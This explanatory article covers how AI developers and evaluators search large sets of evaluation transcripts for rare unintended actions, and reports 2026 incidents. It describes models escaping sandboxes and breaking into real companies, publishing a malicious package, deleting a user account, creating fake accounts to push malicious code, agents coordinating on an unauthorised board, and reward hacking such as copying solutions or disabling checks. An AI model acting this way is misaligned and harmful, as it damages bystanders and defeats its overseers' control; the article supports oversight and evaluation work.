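# Searching very large sets of AI evaluation runs for rare unintended actions, and what the counts mean

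## What is an evaluation run, and why search thousands of them for rare events?

An AI evaluation is a test in which people give a model a task, let it work, and grade the result, usually with a program. Companies that develop large language models run very many of these tests before they release a model, and they generally keep the logs. They use the logs mainly to compute scores, but the logs also record everything the model did during the task, including things nobody asked for. For example, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, searched 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents in which a model had broken into the computers of a real organisation (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). To interpret a figure like "three in 141,006", one has to know what a run is, what the searchers were looking for, and how good they were at finding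 it.

### One run from start to finish

A run is one complete attempt by a model at one evaluation task, from the prompt until the model stops or reaches a limit. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for example, the organisers hide a secret string on a practice machine, and the player has to break in and retrieve it. Players call this string a "flag", but reviewers of logs use the same word for a mark on a suspicious log, so "hidden string" is the clearer term. Human security specialists compete in these exercises, and AI evaluators adopted the format from them. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how the institute's tests have moved since 2023 from questions in a chat window to capture-the-flag challenges and then to simulated attacks with many steps.

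The run begins with a task prompt. AISI's *Tutorial* for Inspect, the institute's evaluation software, includes an example prompt that gives the model the role of a capture-the-flag player, describes the format of the hidden string, and instructs the model to explore the system and submit what it finds. The task usually includes files as well. In *Cybench* (2024), a widely used set of 40 such challenges, the model can read some files directly but must connect to task servers over a network to reach others.

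The model works inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep its commands from affecting anything outside. For Cybench, this is a container (a walled-off compartment on a larger machine) running Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing. This kind of sandbox cannot be sealed completely, because the model needs a network path to its target. The sandbox's configuration determines whether that path ends at the practice servers or continues to the open internet, and telling the model in the prompt that it has no internet access does not change this.

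A language model only produces text. The software around it, called a scaffold, finds the tool calls in that text (such as a shell command or a few lines of Python), runs them in the sandbox, and returns the results to the model. The model might list the services on the target machine, learn that there is a web server, try a default password, get an error message, try something else, and finally open a file containing the string. This repeats until the model submits a correct answer or reaches a limit. AISI's example allows 30 messages and three submissions. Other evaluators allow far more. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) allowed 2.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per run and set no limit on the number of actions.

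A program scores the run instantly, passing or failing it by checking whether the hidden string occurs in the submitted answer. The run also leaves a transcript, which is a stored log of the prompts, the model's reasoning where the developer keeps it, and the tool calls and their results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. The transcript can also be an incomplete record of harm. If a model alters a machine somewhere else, the transcript contains the command and any response, but may contain nothing about what happened to the machine afterwards.

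### Why the counts grow so large, and why scores are not enough

The number of runs is the number of tasks multiplied by the numbers of repeats, models and checkpoints. Repeats are necessary because a model's output varies, so the same model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Dubois and colleagues ran the 40 Cybench tasks ten times each, which makes 400 runs. Anthropic's system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for Claude Mythos Preview describes ten trials on each of 35 Cybench challenges and one attempt at each of the 1,507 tasks in CyberGym, a test of finding known weaknesses in open-source software. It also describes five trials from each of 50 starting points in a test on the Firefox browser. That is 350 + 1,507 + 250 = 2,107 runs for a single model. The Cybench comparison also included three older models with 30 trials each per challenge, which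 added 3,150 runs.

The number of runs multiplies again because developers save versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and test some of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 also mentions a "helpful-only" version, without safeguards. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes a passage in which Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts at random from a mixture that included two partly trained snapshots of that model and the final one. If a developer put four versions of each of ten models through the three tests above, the total would be 2,107 × 4 × 10 = 84,280 runs, not counting other tests or anything that outside partners build.

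For anyone interested in rare behaviour, these numbers are an opportunity. If a model does something harmful in one run out of 20,000, and the runs are independent of each other, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − 1/20,000)ⁿ. With 400 runs the chance is about 2%. With 100,000 runs it is above 99%, and one should expect about five cases. Rates of this order are not fanciful. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic puts certain unwanted behaviours, such as working around safety classifiers, at fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored in internal use. (A completion is a single output of the model, and one run may contain thousands of them, so this is not a rate per run.)

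Transcripts are worth reading even when every run has a score, because a pass or a fail carries almost no information about how the model got there. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from many evaluators. An agent that fixes a software bug may have understood it, or may have copied the repair from the project's own history. One coding agent may fail because of a minor syntax error and another because it deleted an entire branch of the project, and both score zero. The scores can also be wrong. Anthropic found grading errors in its Cybench results that had marked successful submissions as incorrect. A capture-the-flag run in which the model attacks a stranger's server and finds nothing there would score zero, the same as a run in which the model gave up after ten minutes.

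### What counts as an unintended action

An unintended action is something the model did that the people who set the task neither asked for nor meant to allow. An incident is one real-world event caused by unintended actions, and it may span several runs. Several other things that go wrong in evaluations look like unintended actions in a log, so the term needs a careful definition.

A failed task is the easiest thing to distinguish from an unintended action. A model that tries every password it can think of on the practice machine and runs out of messages has failed, but it has done only what the evaluators wanted it to do. A model can also take an unintended action in a successful run, such as doing damage while retrieving the hidden string.

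A harness fault is an error in the test setup, such as a missing tool, a broken scoring program, or a sandbox with unplanned internet access. Such faults are common enough that Anthropic advises evaluators to suspect the task before the model when a strong model fails every one of many attempts. The fault is not an action of the model, although it can make one possible. In misuse, a person asks for something harmful and the model complies, so the result is what that person intended.

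Reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task, is harder to separate from unintended actions. Kirgis and colleagues list cybersecurity agents that found the solutions to challenges in online blogs. The evaluators presumably did not mean to permit this, so it was also an unintended action. The two concepts overlap because reward hacking is defined by how an action relates to the score, and unintended actions by what the evaluators allowed. Copying a solution from a blog makes the score misleading, while guessing the password of an uninvolved company's server harms that company, whether or not the model gains a point by it. Harm of this sort prompted the searches of 2026.

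A single run can also contain both permitted and unintended actions. In one test of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a simulated user instructed the model to escape from its sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model did both, then posted details of its method on several public websites, which nobody had requested. Only the posting was an unintended action, so a reviewer has to judge each action separately rather than the run as a whole.

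The definition is hardest to apply when a model attacks a real company that it believes is part of the exercise. This happened in one of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where to look for the hidden string, but a misconfiguration had left the internet reachable. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real website domain, and in four runs Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company's systems.

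This was an unintended action under the definition, which does not depend on what the model believed. The evaluators had asked for an attack on a fictional company, and neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the test meant to permit one on a bystander. There was also a harness fault, and one could reasonably argue that it was only that, since the task was to attack a company of that name, the model did so, and the false statement about the internet came from the evaluators. Anthropic initially judged its incidents to be closer to a "harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the model's alignment.

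The definition leaves out what the model believed because reviewers cannot observe it. They can only read the model's written reasoning, which is open to more than one interpretation. In September 2026, after a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on the basis of Claude's own statements, and found biased reasoning and recklessness in the same transcripts. According to this later account, Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and had assumed, almost without question, that the company was in scope. If the definition exempted sincere mistakes, the number of incidents could depend on which of Anthropic's two assessments one accepted, even though both were based on the same transcripts. Without that exemption, an excusable error and a reckless one count the same, so the count does not measure how much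 the model is to blame.

### The basic measures, in one table

In an invented example, a developer has 50,000 stored runs. In 40,000 of them the sandbox was sealed, so an attack on an outside system was impossible. The other 10,000 had an open connection, and five of those contain an attack on a real system. The exposure, which is the number of runs in which the behaviour was possible, is therefore 10,000. The developer collects 8,000 of these 10,000 transcripts and puts them through a scanner, a program or language model that reads transcripts and flags those that may contain the behaviour. A person then reads every flagged transcript.

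| | Searched and flagged | Searched, not flagged | Not searched | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Harmless runs | 80 | 7,916 | 1,999 | 9,995 |
| Total | 83 | 7,917 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all relevant runs that contain the behaviour, here 5 in 10,000, or 0.05%. If the developer divided by all 50,000 stored runs, the rate would look five times lower, although the extra 40,000 runs could not have produced a case. Coverage is the share of relevant runs that were reviewed, here 8,000 of 10,000, or 80%.

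Recall is the share of true cases, among the transcripts searched, that the search finds. The scanner caught three of the four true cases, so recall is 75%. Specificity is the share of harmless transcripts that the scanner does not flag, here 7,916 of 7,996, or 99%. Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that are true cases, here 3 of 83, or 3.6%.

A scanner with 99% specificity can be wrong in 80 of its 83 flags because harmless runs outnumber true cases by about 2,000 to one, so wrongly flagging even 1% of them produces far more false flags than there are true cases. Low precision is tolerable here, since a person can read 83 transcripts. A missed case is much worse because nobody will ever look at it, so Kirgis and colleagues recommend that a search for rare events keep the risk of misses as low as possible. Overall accuracy is useless here, because a scanner that never flagged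 anything would still classify about 99.95% of the 10,000 runs correctly.

The count also depends on chance. If the developer repeated the same 10,000 runs with the same model, the number of true cases would probably not be five again. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated so that over many repetitions it contains the true value a stated share of the time, usually 95%. For five cases in 10,000 independent runs, the 95% interval for the underlying rate is about 1.6 to 11.7 cases per 10,000. The upper end is about seven times the lower, even if the search finds every true case.

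Neither an outsider nor the developer sees the whole table. The developer knows only that its scanner flagged 83 transcripts and that three of them were real. To estimate the total of five from those three, a reader needs to know how many runs could have shown the behaviour (10,000), how many the reviewers searched (8,000), and what share of the true cases in the searched runs the search would have caught (its recall, 75%). The estimate is then 3 ÷ (0.80 × 0.75) = 5. If recall were 25%, the estimate would be 15. The calculation also assumes that the unsearched runs resemble the searched ones, and they may not. Anthropic's search in July missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access, and when the company scanned them in August it found a fourth incident.

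## What did the large reviews of 2026 search, and what did they find?

Anthropic began searching its logs because of an attack by another company's models, which was discovered without a log search. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a language model plus the scaffold that lets it act, so one agent working on one task is roughly one run.) OpenAI had meant the sandbox to be sealed, but the agents got out through a previously unknown software vulnerability. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of such cases, Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and said so publicly the next day.

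OpenAI's disclosure concerned several of its models, which gave little idea of the scale because a single model can run as any number of agents at once. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them had joined the attack. This counts as one incident comprising about 700 runs. The agents' decisions to join were not independent, because they could read each other's messages.

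### Anthropic's search of 141,006 runs

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check whether Claude had also reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed. On 23 July, the first day of the review, Anthropic's reviewers found transcripts in which Claude might have gone online, and the company stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. By 24 July the reviewers had identified three incidents. Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July, along with Irregular, the outside firm whose test environments were involved. It published its findings on 30 July and encouraged other developers to do similar reviews.

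The reviewers needed about a day to find the incidents, although the earliest had been in the logs since April. Until July, nobody had looked at all the logs. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but had generally run automated reviews only afterward, on a sample of transcripts. The three incidents made up just six of the 141,006 runs, so a sample could easily miss them.

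The figure of 141,006 is the number of cybersecurity runs in which Anthropic believed, in July, that Claude could have obtained an internet connection. It does not include every run Anthropic had stored, and Claude did not necessarily have a connection in the runs it does include. Because there were so many transcripts and Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly, it relied on what it calls an agentic search, which generally means that an AI agent decides where to look and what to open.

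Also, the reviewers were looking specifically for signs that Claude had reached the internet from inside a test. Their search was not designed to find destructive actions a model took inside a properly sealed sandbox. The three incidents are therefore cases of unauthorised access to outside systems, and the count does not measure how often Claude misbehaved in ways that harmed nobody outside.

### The three incidents

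In the most serious of the three incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target of the same name. Across four runs, the model extracted passwords and similar credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the run that Anthropic later studied most closely, it also deleted a user's account. The model came across user accounts that looked like leftovers from a capture-the-flag exercise. Anthropic suspects that other AI instances had created them, so one run may have found accounts left by another.

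Claude Mythos 5 found a document in its test environment that told employees of a fictional company to install software that did not exist. The model published a malicious program under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI removed it within an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that automatically examine new packages. One firm's system leaked credentials, which the model used to get into the firm's live database.

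The test environment automatically shut down an unreleased research model's target machine after 24 hours. While looking for it, the model scanned roughly 9,000 other targets and broke into an unrelated company's application. It stopped after recognising that the company was real. Anthropic initially wrote in its September account that the model had penetrated several neighbouring systems, but corrected this a day later to say that the model had tried several and got into one.

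Each of these runs had between 10 and 34 hours of active work. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model directed about the first 1,800 of its 2,074 actions at its intended target before it came across the real company. Anyone who read only those 1,800 actions would have seen an ordinary capture-the-flag attempt that was not going well.

### The fourth incident and the scan of 481 million transcripts

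Anthropic's staff noticed the transcripts missing from the July search while preparing material for METR, which the company had asked for an independent review. In them they found the fourth incident, which dated from January 2026. The July search had not included these transcripts, so even a perfect scanner would have missed the incident. The discovery was lucky, because the staff were not checking whether their search had been complete.

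The incident involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally cut itself off from its target by giving the target a network address that another machine was already using, which made the task impossible. It tried to abort the task eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's test software prevented this. It then looked for other ways to reach the target, broke into an uninvolved third party's machine, took administrator rights, and read one person's personal information there. The run ended only when the model used up its token budget.

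This case raised the total from three incidents in six runs to four incidents in seven runs. Anthropic has not examined the January case as closely as the other three, partly because it found the case later and partly because the checkpoint belongs to an older model that was trained considerably differently. On a preliminary reading, the company does not consider it more severe than the others.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team (the group that tests models for dangerous capabilities), many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, and logs from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 1.9%), which Claude then reviewed.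 The search found the four known incidents again and no other cases "of similar or worse severity".

The 481 million transcripts are about 3,400 times as many as the 141,006 runs in July, but transcripts and runs are different units. A single run can contribute several transcripts, because the total includes logs of subagents, which are helpers that an AI agent starts to work on part of its task. The total also includes a great deal of material from training rather than evaluations. It shows how widely Anthropic searched, but it would be a poor denominator for a rate of misbehaviour in evaluations.

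The wording of the result also does not rule out less serious cases, some of which Anthropic had reported in August. It had run automated monitors over recent internal evaluations and found several sandboxes with configuration errors that models had used, though none of this compromised outside systems. It found no run in which a model had broken out of the company's own sandbox software to reach outside resources that were off limits. A count that included every use of an unintended means of access would therefore be higher than four, but Anthropic did not give a number for these cases.

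By Anthropic's account, the company had found all four incidents before it began scanning 481 million transcripts. A search of 141,006 runs, which took about a day, found three of them, and the fourth came from the set of transcripts that this search had left out. The larger scan found no fifth case of comparable severity, which is useful to know but depends heavily on how good the scan was. Some press coverage reversed the order of events. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* presents the larger scan as the effort required to find the four incidents.

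### One test builder and one misunderstanding

All four incidents occurred in evaluations that Irregular built for Anthropic, as SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* also reports. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company noticed until July. All four prompts contained the same false statement about the internet that appeared in the Opus 4.7 case, and none specified which systems were in scope.

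The models reached the internet by different routes. Opus 4.7's container had a direct connection. Mythos 5 used credentials that it found during the task. The research model went through the practice machines it was supposed to attack, which had internet access, as the early version of Opus 4.6 had done in January. The problem was therefore a shared assumption by everyone involved that somebody had closed the connection, rather than one wrong setting on one machine. At least one of Irregular's environments was open in January, and others were still open in the months before Anthropic stopped the tests on 23 July.

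Obstructed tasks were also common in these incidents. Opus 4.7 had trouble with its simulated target before it turned to the real company, the research model's target had shut down, and the early Opus 4.6 had disabled its own. The Mythos 5 case is less clear, because publishing the package may have been an intended solution to the exercise, but on a simulated registry rather than the real one. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to confirm before testing that a challenge can be solved, because agents often look for other routes when a target is offline. If that is right, an open connection was rarely enough by itself to cause an incident, and most runs in the same environments may have had no incident simply because the target worked.

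The Next Web concludes from the shared builder that this was a problem in the supply chain for evaluations, not four independent failures of models. That is hard to dispute as an account of how the models got online. Each incident had a different victim or set of victims, but the four are not independent pieces of evidence about how often test environments are open to the internet.

### The UK AI Security Institute's tests with internet access

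On 4 August, five days after Anthropic's first report, AISI published a case in which it had deliberately given a model internet access, as it normally did for cybersecurity tests at that time. The model, Claude Mythos 5, had been set a capture-the-flag challenge on a simulated network. As in Anthropic's own tests, it ran without the safeguards against cyber misuse that accompany generally released models.

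When the model failed to reach its goal, it looked for a solution on the real internet and attacked a software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. According to TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5 attacca GitHub durante un test di sicurezza*, the model submitted malicious code to the project and created fake accounts to persuade the owner to accept it. The attempt failed, and AISI has since decided to run such tests without an internet connection.

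AISI's August report covered 122 runs of this one challenge and counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on 23 October alongside a second AISI report, records such actions in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic's figures cover only Mythos 5, so AISI's larger ones presumably include runs by other models.

The same events can correctly be counted as one incident, ten runs or 19 actions. Both organisations describe a single incident, but Anthropic also writes that the actions affected real people and organisations, in the plural, so a reader who counted each real-world event separately could find more than one. Anthropic's own total of four incidents instead counts four attacks on the same company as one, and the Mythos 5 case as one even though 15 systems ran the malicious package. Incident totals from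 different organisations are therefore difficult to add together. Counts of affected runs are somewhat safer, because it is clearer where a run begins and ends.

By that measure the two organisations found similar numbers, seven affected runs at Anthropic and ten at AISI, but Anthropic's July search covered more than a thousand times as many runs. Much of the difference in rates may come from the test conditions. AISI gave every run an internet connection, and all its runs used a single challenge on which the model was prone to look outside for help. Anthropic's 141,006 runs covered many different tests, and in an unknown share of those runs Claude could not have reached an outside system. The AISI figures come much closer to describing how Mythos 5 behaves when it is stuck and online, though only on that one challenge.

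### Cases at other organisations

Irregular is also linked to cases at Meta and Google. The Next Web reported over the summer on breaches at three laboratories that shared a vendor, and its September article mentions a Meta model that hacked a real company during a safety test. The article gives no number of runs for either company and does not identify who found the breaches or how. These cases add to the number of known incidents and to the concern about one supplier, but they provide no evidence of how well searches work.

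In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had also taken over a German-language wiki and several other sites. OpenAI had chosen not to disclose this until Reuters made it public, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. Researchers then identified at least ten undisclosed sites that OpenAI's agents had used, according to The Next Web. A list of incidents based on developers' announcements would have omitted these cases.

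METR (2026) also did an initial scan of its own evaluations and reported that it currently had no evidence of agents hacking third parties. The statement appears in a 31 August post that is mainly about outsiders trying to break into METR's systems. METR presents the result as provisional and promised a more detailed update. The post does not give the number of runs, the method, or the share of tests with internet access, so the result is weaker evidence than it may seem.

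### The independent investigation of Anthropic's incidents

When Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident on 9 September, it also announced an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four. The agreement gives METR access to employees, who may share confidential information, and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Those transcripts matter most for the count, because METR might be able to look in them for cases that Anthropic's searches missed, as well as reinterpret the seven runs the company had already found.

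The initial agreement was for eight weeks and could be extended. If they began on the day of the announcement, they ended on 4 November. METR published a report about Anthropic on 5 November, but it concerns how the company uses AI to speed up its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this work is separate from METR's investigation of the hacking incidents. Until METR publishes that investigation, the figure of four incidents is based on Anthropic's own searches, the first of which was incomplete.

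The Hugging Face case suggests that an outside investigation can add a good deal. The blogger thezvi (2026) wrote in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's technical report mostly confirmed what people already knew, while METR's went beyond anything he had been considering. That is one commentator's view, and METR had an unusually rich record to work from because OpenAI's agents had sent each other messages. In Anthropic's four incidents each model instance worked alone, so METR may find less that is new about how the attacks unfolded, but it could still find out whether there were other incidents.

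### Who noticed, and how long it took

Hugging Face detected and disclosed the attack within five days of its start, and OpenAI took seven to nine days to connect it to its own agents. Anthropic's incidents went unrecognised for much longer. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations in July, and neither had noticed the break-in. It was still trying to contact the third. PyPI's security systems automatically removed Mythos 5's package, but apparently nobody traced it to an AI evaluation as a result. Outside complaints are an unreliable substitute for a search, because a victim that notices an intrusion may have no way of knowing that a language model was behind it.

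The earliest of the July incidents went undiscovered for about three to four months. The research model's incident probably went undiscovered for three to eight weeks, since a remark in the model's reasoning suggests that the run took place in June. The January incident went undiscovered for six to eight months. Most of the delay came from the months in which nobody had examined the relevant logs. Once Anthropic's reviewers started looking, they found three incidents within a day or so.

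The table compares the reviews for which there is some account of the search or the number of runs. It leaves out the cases at Meta and Google and the later ones at OpenAI. The delays are calculated from the published dates, some of which give only the month.

| Review | Runs searched | Method | Runs affected | Incidents | Delay from event to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and METR on the Hugging Face attack, July–August | About 1,200 agents | Hugging Face detected the attack; OpenAI and METR investigated afterwards | About 700 agents | 1 | At most 5 days (Hugging Face); 7–9 days (OpenAI) |
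| Anthropic, July | 141,006 | Agentic search | 6 | 3 | About 3–4 months for the earliest |
| Anthropic, August | The set missed in July | Scan of the missed transcripts | 1 | 1 | 6–8 months |
| Anthropic, wider scan, published 9 September | About 481 million transcripts | Search for signs of internet access, then review of 9.2 million by Claude | The same 7 | The same 4 | No new incident of similar severity |
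| Anthropic, internal evaluations, August | Recent runs, number not given | Automated monitors | None with harm to outside systems | 0 | None found |
| METR, own evaluations, August | Number not given | Initial scan | None so far | 0 so far | None found |
| AISI, August | 122, all with internet access | Institute's review of its own tests | 10 | 1, with 19 unsanctioned actions | Unclear; published 4 August |

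## How is a very large set of transcripts searched?

Most searches of large log collections use fast, crude methods on the whole set, then slower, more careful ones on what remains. Anthropic, for example, ran a filter over 481 million transcripts and had Claude read only the 9.2 million it flagged. Before running a filter, researchers have to list the logs, define the behaviour they are looking for, and read some transcripts by hand. Afterwards, people have to confirm the findings, work out which runs belong to the same event, and grade how serious each event was.

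The closest thing to a standard procedure is the April 2026 guide by Dubois and colleagues, who work at AISI, METR, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and several other organisations. Its seven steps are to define the purpose of the analysis, build a database of logs, explore the logs, refine the question, develop a scanner, validate it, and use the results. The guide covers log analysis in general, including studies of how often models refuse tasks or flatter users, so some of its advice needs changing when the target is one harmful run in tens of thousands.

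### Listing the logs

A search misses anything in logs that nobody thought to include, as happened in Anthropic's July review. A developer's runs may be in a central archive, on an outside evaluator's servers, in training logs and in individual researchers' folders. Listing them takes little computing power but a lot of staff time, because somebody has to ask every team that runs tests. Comparing the finished list with a record kept for another purpose, such as the scheduler's count of runs started or the bill for model use, can reveal missing runs.

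Searchers usually clean the data at this point, which can throw away incidents. In their worked example, Dubois and colleagues removed empty and incomplete runs. That is sensible for measuring refusals, but if a run crashed after ten hours, the model may have attacked a real system in the ninth. A tool's default settings can also exclude incidents. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) describe a program for analysing very long runs. By default, it examines only one attempt at a task, choosing the earliest successful attempt if there is one. They advise users who need every attempt to select them explicitly. The models in Anthropic's incidents were mostly stuck, so a search that kept the default could easily skip such runs.

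The list may also include a run but only part of its text. In the run that Pilditch and colleagues analysed, helper agents produced 89% of the tokens, so the main agent's log alone would have left out most of the activity. The text also has to include the agent's instructions, because a reader who does not know what the task permitted cannot tell whether an action broke its limits. Kirgis and colleagues point out that these instructions can be difficult to reconstruct, since the test, the scaffold and the model's provider may each contribute part of them.

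### Defining the behaviour and reading some transcripts

Kirgis and colleagues describe writing a definition as a funnel, in which searchers start with a general question, read examples, and gradually narrow the question to a set of necessary and sufficient conditions. "Did the model misbehave?" might become "Did the model send a command to a system outside the test environment that the task did not permit it to use?" The searchers then use examples to settle doubtful cases. Guessing a password on a public company's server would count, but attacking the practice server or installing a standard software package would not.

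CAISI used this process to search its past evaluations for cheating. According to *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, its reviewer models worked best when they had concrete examples of what to flag and what to leave alone, and its staff wrote a separate list of examples for each benchmark. The staff also found that some of their task rules were wrong. One prompt forbade models to look up "any additional information" about a vulnerability, although the staff considered it reasonable to download the affected program's source code. Clearer rules in the prompts reduced the number of false flags. The prompts in Anthropic's four incidents contained no rules about scope for Anthropic's reviewers to check against.

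Writing the definition takes little effort, but if it leaves out a behaviour, no later step can make up for the omission. The definition in Anthropic's July search, for example, left out damage inside a sealed sandbox.

Reading transcripts by hand can improve the definition of the behaviour sought, but it is a poor way to find rare cases. Someone reading 200 random transcripts from Anthropic's 141,006 would have had less than a 1% chance of opening one of the six affected runs. They would still learn what ordinary runs look like and which harmless actions resemble the behaviour sought. Dubois and colleagues suggest choosing transcripts of different lengths, along with runs that came close to a limit, runs with many errors, and successes that took suspiciously few steps. They also suggest reading only the beginning and end of some transcripts to get through more of them, but this could miss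 an attack that lasts a few minutes in the middle of a long run.

The readers may also build the definition around the cases they happened to see. Dubois and colleagues began with models that openly declined to do a task. They later noticed that some models gave up and claimed the challenge was unsolvable, so they had to widen their definition of a refusal to include this.

### The cheap first filter

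A fixed-rule filter is a short program that checks text for patterns. For example, it can look for groups of numbers in the form of an internet address. Addresses in some ranges, such as those beginning with 192.168, are reserved for private networks, so the filter can discard them and flag the rest as possible contact with the public internet. The rule gives the same result every time, and an outsider who has it can repeat the search.

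Rules work well for things with a fixed form but badly for things that can be phrased in many ways. Dubois and colleagues searched for refusals using the terms "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". They found a few, but a manual review showed that the search missed others, partly because newer and older models refused in different words. An internet address is harder to paraphrase, but a filter that recognises only numerical addresses would still miss a model that used a website's name or wrote a script that looked up the address when it ran.

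Filters can also use metadata, such as a run's length, its score or the limit at which it stopped. Kirgis and colleagues used this kind of filter on τ-Bench Airline, which tests a model as an airline's customer-service agent. They suspected that some of the 50 tasks were faulty, so they first picked out tasks that almost no model solved and that stronger models failed more often than weaker ones. They then gave language-model judges the prompt, the log and the official answer, but not the score, and asked whether the agent's result should have counted as correct. Finally, they checked each task by hand. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. Leaving those tasks out raised the average share of tasks that a model solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. A search for harmful actions follows the same sequence of filter, judge and human check.

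Network logs are a third possible source. A firewall or gateway writes them independently of the scaffold, so they can include connections that a background program opened and that don't appear in the transcript. They contain little about why a connection was made. CAISI found that models in its own evaluations used the internet most often to install software, and also to consult documentation and a public database of factorised numbers. A filter for any outside connection will therefore flag many harmless runs.

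False flags are acceptable at an early stage because later steps can remove them. CAISI deliberately began with "overzealous" reviewers that flagged, for instance, every internet search. Another simple criterion flagged any successful solution that differed from the intended one. That works for finding cheating, but it would miss harmful actions in failed runs.

### Language models as judges

A judge is a language model that receives a transcript and a rubric (written criteria with definitions and examples) and returns a verdict in a fixed format. It can recognise behaviour that has no fixed wording. Dubois and colleagues recommend asking the judge to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict and to list the numbers of the relevant messages, because judges sometimes report content that is not in the transcript. Some judges start solving the task instead of grading it, and others refuse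 to analyse the material. A search for attacks should record such a refusal as an unread transcript, because a program might otherwise treat the missing flag as a sign that the run was harmless.

Inspect Scout and Docent are two tools for searching large sets of transcripts. With Scout, an open-source library from Meridian Labs, the user selects transcripts from an archive and writes scanners, which are text patterns or questions for a language model. The user can try the scanners on ten transcripts before running them on thousands. Scout stores the model's explanations with links to the messages, queries the model again if an answer has the wrong format, and compares the model's verdicts with human labels. With Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, the user describes a behaviour in ordinary language, a language model looks for matching transcripts, and the user refines the description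 until the results make sense.

Dubois and colleagues used Scout on 1,247 transcripts of capture-the-flag attempts by four models, and had a judge model classify each one by whether the model had refused the task. On 400 labelled examples, the judge achieved an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.998 out of 1. It was right 99.0% of the time when choosing among four types of response. The paper names both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, so it is unclear which model produced these results.

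These results come from a favourable case. Refusals were common enough to affect the scores, and a member of the research team supplied the labels. After looking at the validation results, the team changed its definition of an indirect refusal and tested the new version on the same validation set. Kirgis and colleagues recommend testing a finished rubric on transcripts that nobody used to improve it. A judge that almost never errs on refusals may do much worse on an attack that differs from the permitted exercise only in who owns the target.

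In CAISI's search, staff combined the verdicts of several reviewer models to reduce the effect of one model's occasional mistakes, and used disagreements between them to find unclear rules in the rubric. The reviewers had trouble telling from a transcript whether the tested model had succeeded, so the staff gave them its score. The staff also gave them the intended solution to each task, which greatly improved their reliability on capture-the-flag challenges, where organisers hide the target string in many different ways.

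*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, gives lower bounds for how often models solved a task by cheating. They did so in 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench logs, a figure based on only four runs that CAISI identified, three by GPT-5 and one by OpenAI's o3, which implies roughly 1,300 logs in total. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs in open-source software, the figures were 0.1% for looking up newer versions of the code and 0.2% for disabling the checks. On an internal version of CVE-Bench, which asks the model to exploit a particular known vulnerability, the figure was 4.8%, because models crashed the target server by other means. These percentages count only successful cheating, so they exclude runs in which a model searched for the answer online and still failed.

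In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) looked for a broader range of behaviour. They ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks. They used Docent, with GPT-5 as the judge, to analyse 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks: AssistantBench (finding information on the web), SciCode (scientific programming) and CORE-Bench (reproducing published research). The rubrics covered six topics, including broken instructions, failed tool calls and cheating. Their findings included eight cases in which an AssistantBench agent came across the answer online, in a copy of the test data or a research paper.

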